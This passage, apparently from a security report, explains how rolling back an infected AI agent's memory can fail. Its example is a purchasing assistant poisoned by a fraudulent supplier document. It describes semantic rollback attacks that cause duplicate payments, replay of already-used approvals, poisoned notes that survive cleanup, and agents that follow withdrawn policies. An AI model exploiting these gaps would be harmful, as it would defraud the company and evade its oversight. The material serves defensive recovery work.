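Here $s_i$ is the saved state of a covered component, $\rho_j$ is whatever state an uncovered component happens to be in, and $W^{t_r}$ is the outside world at the time of the restore. In a memory rollback, $K$ may contain nothing but the memory. Every element of $\hat{X}$ can be genuine and undamaged, yet the combination may never have existed before. Wu and colleagues describe five kinds of failure that follow from this, shown here with examples from the purchasing company:

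| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state coverage | The snapshot omits something the agent needs | The restored memory records that a buyer has checked the price list, but the folder contains a newer list that nobody has checked |
| Inconsistent checkpoint state | The snapshot combines components from different moments | The task list marks a supplier's record as corrected, but the record dates from before the correction |
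| External state mismatch | The restored memory depends on an outside fact that has changed | The assistant sends confidential quotations to a buyer who left on day 7 |
| Unbound nondeterministic replay | The agent repeats a step with a different result, but an earlier decision still applies | The assistant compares quotations again and picks another supplier, using the approval a buyer gave for Halden |
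| Unrecorded external effects | The rollback removes the record of an action but not the action | The assistant pays an invoice twice |

In three demonstrations, a restored agent relied on an earlier clean scan to release software that contained malware, forwarded mail from the wrong mailbox, and paid twice under one approval. These failures can occur even when the snapshot is undamaged and the restore program works correctly.

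### How often the failures occurred

The researchers then tested five of the systems on 347 tasks each, using agents that ran on DeepSeek-V4. Most were command-line tasks, but some involved databases or a simulated household. In each run, the researchers restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and checked for each failure.

| System | What it restores | Incomplete coverage | Inconsistent checkpoint | External mismatch | Different replay | Unrecorded effect |
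|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Framework state | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | Framework state | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | Project files and the last conversation turn | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | Project files, task history or both | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | The whole virtual machine | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |

E2B avoids the two internal failures because it saves files and running programs together. Hermes and Cline are prone to inconsistent restores because they can restore the files to one point in time but leave the conversation at another. E2B's snapshots still don't cover outside services, and its agents took a different path in half of the replays.

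The percentages overstate the danger in one respect, because the researchers counted a difference as relevant to security if it could make the task fail or change its outcome, which includes many ordinary mistakes. However, they built attacks from a sample of 30 of these failures, and all 30 worked. The figures for unrecorded effects are probably too low for an agent like the purchasing assistant, because few of the test tasks made lasting changes through an outside service. An assistant that pays invoices every day has many more chances to repeat an action.

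Wu and colleagues also found 1,357 phrases in the saved states whose meaning depended on when the agent read them. The most common was "now", with 222 occurrences, followed by "current state", with 178. A note to the purchasing assistant to use the current price list can refer to a different list after a restore. They recommend recording exact dates, versions and identities instead, which takes little effort and also helps investigators date an infection.

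### Paying the same invoice twice

Suppose Halden's invoice 118, for €400, arrives on day 2, and the assistant pays it on day 6. On day 10 the company discovers the Brightline infection and restores the assistant's clean memory from day 3.

| Moment | Invoice 118 in the assistant's memory | Payments in the bank's records |
|---|---|---|
| End of day 3 | €400, due on day 12 | None |
| End of day 6 | Paid | €400, reference A |
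| Day 10, after the restore | €400, due on day 12 | €400, reference A |
| Day 11 | Paid | €400, reference A, and €400, reference B |

On day 11 the assistant finds an unpaid invoice that is almost due and pays it. Halden has now received €800. The restored note was accurate on day 3, so a check for malicious content would not have flagged it.

Many payment services guard against repeated requests by having the caller attach a unique reference to each one. If the service receives the same reference again, it returns the earlier result instead of making a second payment. This makes the request idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. But the safeguard fails if the language model makes up the reference, because it will probably make up a different one when it repeats the request.

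*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the deliberate use of this weakness a semantic rollback attack. The paper is the source of the warning in *Always-On Agents* that rollback itself gives attackers a new opportunity. Zheng, Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B against a simulated bank that rejected duplicate references. All 10 restores led to a second payment, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did. Setting the model's randomness to zero does not reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the model's output.

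The experiment restored the agent to a point just before the payment, so it shows what happens when an agent reaches the same task again. It doesn't measure how often a rollback of several days would make an agent reach the same task again. Zheng and colleagues also collected user reports and documentation from 12 agent frameworks and found problems with repeated or leftover actions in all of them. None guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once.

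For invoices, an ordinary program can compute the reference from facts that stay the same, such as the supplier's identity and the invoice number. The second request then has the same reference as the first, even if the model words it differently. This works only if the bank still has the old reference on file, which may not be the case after a rollback of several months.

### Using an approval again

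Suppose orders above €500 need a manager's approval. On day 3, a manager approves one order for a printer, and the assistant saves the approval code in its memory. It uses the code on day 5. After the rollback to day 3, the code is back in memory and appears unused, so the assistant may attach it to another large order.

The same rollback can revive an approval that has expired or that the manager has withdrawn. In each case the code itself is authentic, so a check of its digital signature succeeds. The ordering system needs further information to reject it:

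| What happened after day 3 | What the ordering system must check |
|---|---|
| The assistant used the approval | A record of used approvals |
| The approval expired | The expiry date in the signed approval, compared with a reliable clock |
| The manager withdrew the approval | A current list of withdrawn approvals |
| The assistant wants to use it for something else | The order, supplier and amount named in the approval |

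Zheng and colleagues tested whether a simulated service would accept an approval that had already been used. The service accepted it in both trials when it checked only the signature, but rejected every attempt when it kept its own record of used approvals. Two trials are enough to demonstrate the flaw, because a signature doesn't show whether an approval has been used since it was signed.

The rollback must also leave the record of used approvals intact. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores passwords and access codes, in which a single-use code reappeared after someone restored Vault's database from a snapshot. If the purchasing company restores its approval system along with the assistant, it could make every approval used since the snapshot valid again.

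Two copies of a restored agent can also act on the same approval at the same time. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) started several processes that all resumed the same paused LangGraph task after a single human approval. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action. Khan then added a gate that requires each process to claim the approval in a shared database before it runs any step. In all 10 repetitions on each of two databases, one process succeeded and the gate blocked the rest. An operator should shut down the infected agent before starting the restored one, and make sure the infected agent cannot restart automatically.

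Services should check authority again when they carry out an action. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested such a check on 448 scripted cases, including payments, and it rejected all 112 operations that relied on outdated authority. Their study concerns agents that work around a failed tool, but a restored agent also needs a fresh check. Warning the model is less reliable. In 68 other runs, agents kept planning unprotected operations after receiving a genuine message that a security check had failed.

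### Recording actions outside the restored memory

The remedy in both examples is to keep a separate log that the rollback does not touch, where a program records every action the company cannot easily undo. The agent must not be able to alter this log, for the same reasons that it must not be able to delete its backups.

If the program is interrupted between making the payment and recording it, paying first can lead to a second payment, and recording first can lead to no payment at all. Wu and colleagues built 96 test workflows with payments, messages and changes to online resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record. Recovery failed in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first. Changing the order therefore does not solve the problem, although these failure rates apply only to interruptions at the worst possible moment.

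A log with two entries per action does better. Before paying, the program records the planned payment with its fixed reference. After the bank replies, it adds the result. When a restored agent later asks to pay the invoice, the program looks for the reference in the log:

| What the log contains | What the program does |
|---|---|
| A plan and a result | Returns the recorded result without paying |
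| A plan without a result | Asks the bank whether it has a payment with this reference |
| Nothing | Treats the payment as new and applies the usual checks |

The method in the middle row works only if the bank can look up a payment by its reference. If the agent sent an email or placed an order through a website, a person may have to find out what happened.

*ACRFence* proposes a more flexible log for tools without fixed references. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the recorded ones. If a request has the same meaning as an earlier one, the program returns the earlier response. If the recipient or another important detail has changed, the program blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new line of work. It also warns the agent before the agent tries to use an approval that has already been used up.

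Zheng and colleagues have not built or tested this defence. The comparing model could treat two separate €400 invoices from Halden as one, or miss a duplicate because the wording differs. A recorded response can also contain text from a malicious document, so an operator recovering from an infection should return only the necessary fields, such as the amount, date and payment reference.

The log is also useful after an infection, because restoring the assistant's memory doesn't undo its actions. The rollback removes the assistant's record of the Brightline order, but the company still has to cancel that order or pay for it. Wu and colleagues give a more serious example, in which an agent creates an access key for a cloud service and a restore erases the key's identifier. The agent then creates a second key and manages only that one, while the first remains active. An infected agent could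 leave behind a key that gives an attacker access even after the agent's memory is clean. An investigator should use the log to review every action since the restore point and decide whether to accept it, reverse it or warn someone about it.

*AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent's context and working environment to the same checkpoint, but keeps notes from earlier attempts for the agent to use when it tries again. After an infection, notes written by the model could carry the malicious instruction back into the clean memory. The purchasing company could instead have a program add a plain list of payments and orders made since day 3.

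Companies should test whether their framework repeats completed actions after a restore, because the documentation can be wrong. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restore does not repeat completed work, but Khan found that version 1.15.2 repeated completed methods that had outside effects. LangGraph 1.2.9 reused recorded results after a planned pause but repeated recorded work after a sudden crash. Khan's tests used no language model, so the repetition came from the frameworks.

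### What Google's session rewind leaves unchanged

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), which ChronoMem extends, documents similar limits for its rewind function. According to ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*, the operator chooses a request, and ADK undoes that request and all later ones in the session. For example, after requests A, B and C, choosing B returns the session to its state after A. The undone requests stay in the log for investigators, but ADK leaves them out of what it sends to the model.

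The rewind restores only the session's own state and files. It does not restore state shared across a user's sessions or the whole application, and the developer has to handle any outside systems. Suppose the purchasing assistant reads the fraudulent document in one session and saves Brightline as the preferred supplier in the user's shared state. Rewinding the session removes the document from the conversation, but the preference stays and affects every later session. The model also no longer has the document that would show where the preference came from.

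ADK also does not update the state, files and log in a single transaction, so an interruption could leave some restored and others not. Google therefore advises against rewinding a session while it is active.

A separate kit from the company IQ AI, also called ADK, has a rewind function that does not change entries in external memory services. If the assistant keeps its long-term notes in such a service, a rewind would not remove them.

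### Agents that exchange messages

Suppose the purchasing assistant works with a second agent, the accounts assistant, which pays suppliers. On day 5, the purchasing assistant sends it Brightline's bank details. The company later restores the purchasing assistant to day 3, but not the accounts assistant. The accounts assistant still has the message, but the purchasing assistant has no record of sending it. The accounts assistant may pay Brightline, or mention the supplier in a reply and so infect the purchasing assistant again.

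A set of restore points, one for each agent, is consistent if it contains no message that one agent has received and the sender has not yet sent. For agents $p$ and $q$ with saved states $S_p$ and $S_q$, every message $m$ from $p$ to $q$ must satisfy

$$\mathrm{receive}(m) \in S_q \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{send}(m) \in S_p.$$

The reverse is allowed. If the purchasing assistant's snapshot includes sending an order and the accounts assistant's snapshot does not include receiving it, the message was still on its way. The company has to save the message and deliver it after the restore, or the order will be lost.

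In the example, the company has to restore the accounts assistant to a point before it received Brightline's details. That restore can create a new mismatch. Suppose the purchasing assistant saves its memory every evening and the accounts assistant saves at noon. Every morning the purchasing assistant sends a list of orders, and every afternoon the accounts assistant replies with a list of payments. Restoring the purchasing assistant to the evening of day 3 then has these consequences:

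1. The accounts assistant has the orders from the morning of day 4, which the purchasing assistant has no record of sending. The company restores the accounts assistant to noon on day 3.
2. The purchasing assistant has the payment list from the afternoon of day 3, which the accounts assistant now has no record of sending. The company restores the purchasing assistant to the evening of day 2.
3. The accounts assistant has the orders from the morning of day 3, which the purchasing assistant now has no record of sending. The company restores the accounts assistant to noon on day 2.

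The rollbacks continue until both agents are back at their starting state. Distributed systems researchers call this the domino effect. Daily snapshots of both agents did not prevent it, because no noon snapshot is consistent with any evening snapshot.

If both agents save their memories every evening after all the day's messages have arrived, the two snapshots of day 3 are consistent, and the company can restore both without going back to an earlier day. The simplest way to arrange this is to pause the agents briefly, deliver any waiting messages and then save both memories.

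*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) describes a method for saving the state of several programs without pausing them. One program saves its state and immediately sends a special message, called a marker, to every program it communicates with. When a program receives its first marker, it saves its own state and sends out markers in turn. Each program also records messages that were in transit, which are those that arrive from another program after it has saved its own state but before that program's marker arrives. The method requires that messages between any two programs arrive in the order they were sent and that none are lost. Agents that communicate by email or through a shared document may not meet this requirement.

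A consistent set of snapshots can still be infected. If both assistants' snapshots from day 5 contain the Brightline details, those snapshots match. The company needs a consistent set from before the infection reached any of the agents.

Discarding a week of the accounts assistant's work because of one message may also be wasteful. Older recovery methods avoid this by logging messages and replaying them to a restored program, which then behaves as it did before. A language model may respond differently to the same messages, so the replay has to reuse its recorded responses, as ActiveGraph does. The company could instead leave the accounts assistant's memory in place, remove the Brightline message and everything derived from it, and send a correction. This is its only option for suppliers' agents, which it cannot restore.

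### Looking for surviving copies

Before the restored assistant resumes work, the company has to check whether the malicious instruction survives anywhere else the assistant reads, including the search index, saved summaries, working files, scheduled tasks and memory shared with other agents. The company should also compare the restored notes with its bank statements, open orders, current approvals and staff list to find what is out of date. Zhang and Liu note that a snapshot can be consistent and still contain a plan whose assumptions no longer hold.

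Some memory systems mark an entry as invalid but still return it in searches, so checking the stored records alone can be misleading. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* tested five memory systems in nine scenarios, each with a withdrawn company policy and the stricter policy that replaced it. Nine language models then chose an action. On Graphiti, and on Mem0 with its built-in filter switched off, the search returned the withdrawn policy in all 81 combinations of scenario and model on each system, and ranked it above the current one. The agents followed the withdrawn policy in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

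Telling the models to disregard outdated facts lowered this only to 37.2%, because the text they received did not label the outdated policy. Filtering out invalid entries before the model read them lowered it to zero. Zep marked some policies as withdrawn but did not pass those marks to the application, so the application could not filter this way. These were ordinary policies, not planted instructions, but an operator who marks a malicious note as invalid relies on the same mechanism. The safest test is to search the restored memory with a normal question, such as who supplies toner, and read the entries returned.

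The filter worked less well once an agent had saved a decision based on the withdrawn policy, because the decision counted as a valid entry. When the researchers stored these decisions directly, agents on the next task took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs despite the filter, and two tasks later the rate was 83.1%. When Graphiti processed the decisions in its usual way, it kept only 22 of 358 as current entries, and the rates were 7.5% and 12.8%. The way a system stores an agent's own notes therefore strongly affects how much an infection persists through them.

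A second agent is a poor check if it reads from the same memory. In one experiment, three agents shared a memory store. One acted, one reviewed and one planned the next step. When the acting agent made the unsafe choice, the reviewer made it too in 96.3% of runs, although it received a separate question and never saw the acting agent's proposal. When the acting agent did not save its decision, the figure was 81.7%.

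Filtering every agent's reads from the start prevented all unsafe choices in 810 runs. But no agent in those runs had yet saved a bad decision, and after a real infection the agents may have saved many. The company should examine the notes other agents wrote after reading from the infected memory, and have a person or an agent with separate records review the result.

### How complete a cleanup can claim to be

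Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, survey 683 papers on agents that change through their own experience, and find little evidence on whether recoveries repair the items derived from a harmful one. They point out that a single successful attempt is enough to prove an attack, but a recovery has to cover every place from which the content could return. The survey measures the completeness of a rollback over the derived items that investigators have discovered:

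$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{derived items removed or repaired}}{\text{derived items found}}.$$

If the purchasing company finds 13 notes derived from the fraudulent document and removes all 13, the completeness is 100%, even if it missed others. A report on the recovery should therefore list the stores the investigators searched, the methods they used and any store they could not read.

Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many derived notes have not been found. Suppose a search for words connected with Brightline finds 10 derived notes and a trace through the provenance records finds 9, with 6 notes in both results, for a total of 13 different notes. If the two methods find notes independently, the estimated total is $10 \times 9 / 6 = 15$, so about two notes remain. The real number is probably higher, because both methods tend to miss the same notes. For example,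 both would miss a reworded rule about same-day dispatch that was saved without provenance.

The company should then run the restored assistant on ordinary purchasing tasks with its payment and messaging tools disconnected. If the assistant passes, it can start work with a low spending limit and human approval for new suppliers. The survey recommends testing again after the agent has resumed learning. For the purchasing assistant, a good time would be after the next toner order, the first purchase that the old dispatch rule could influence.
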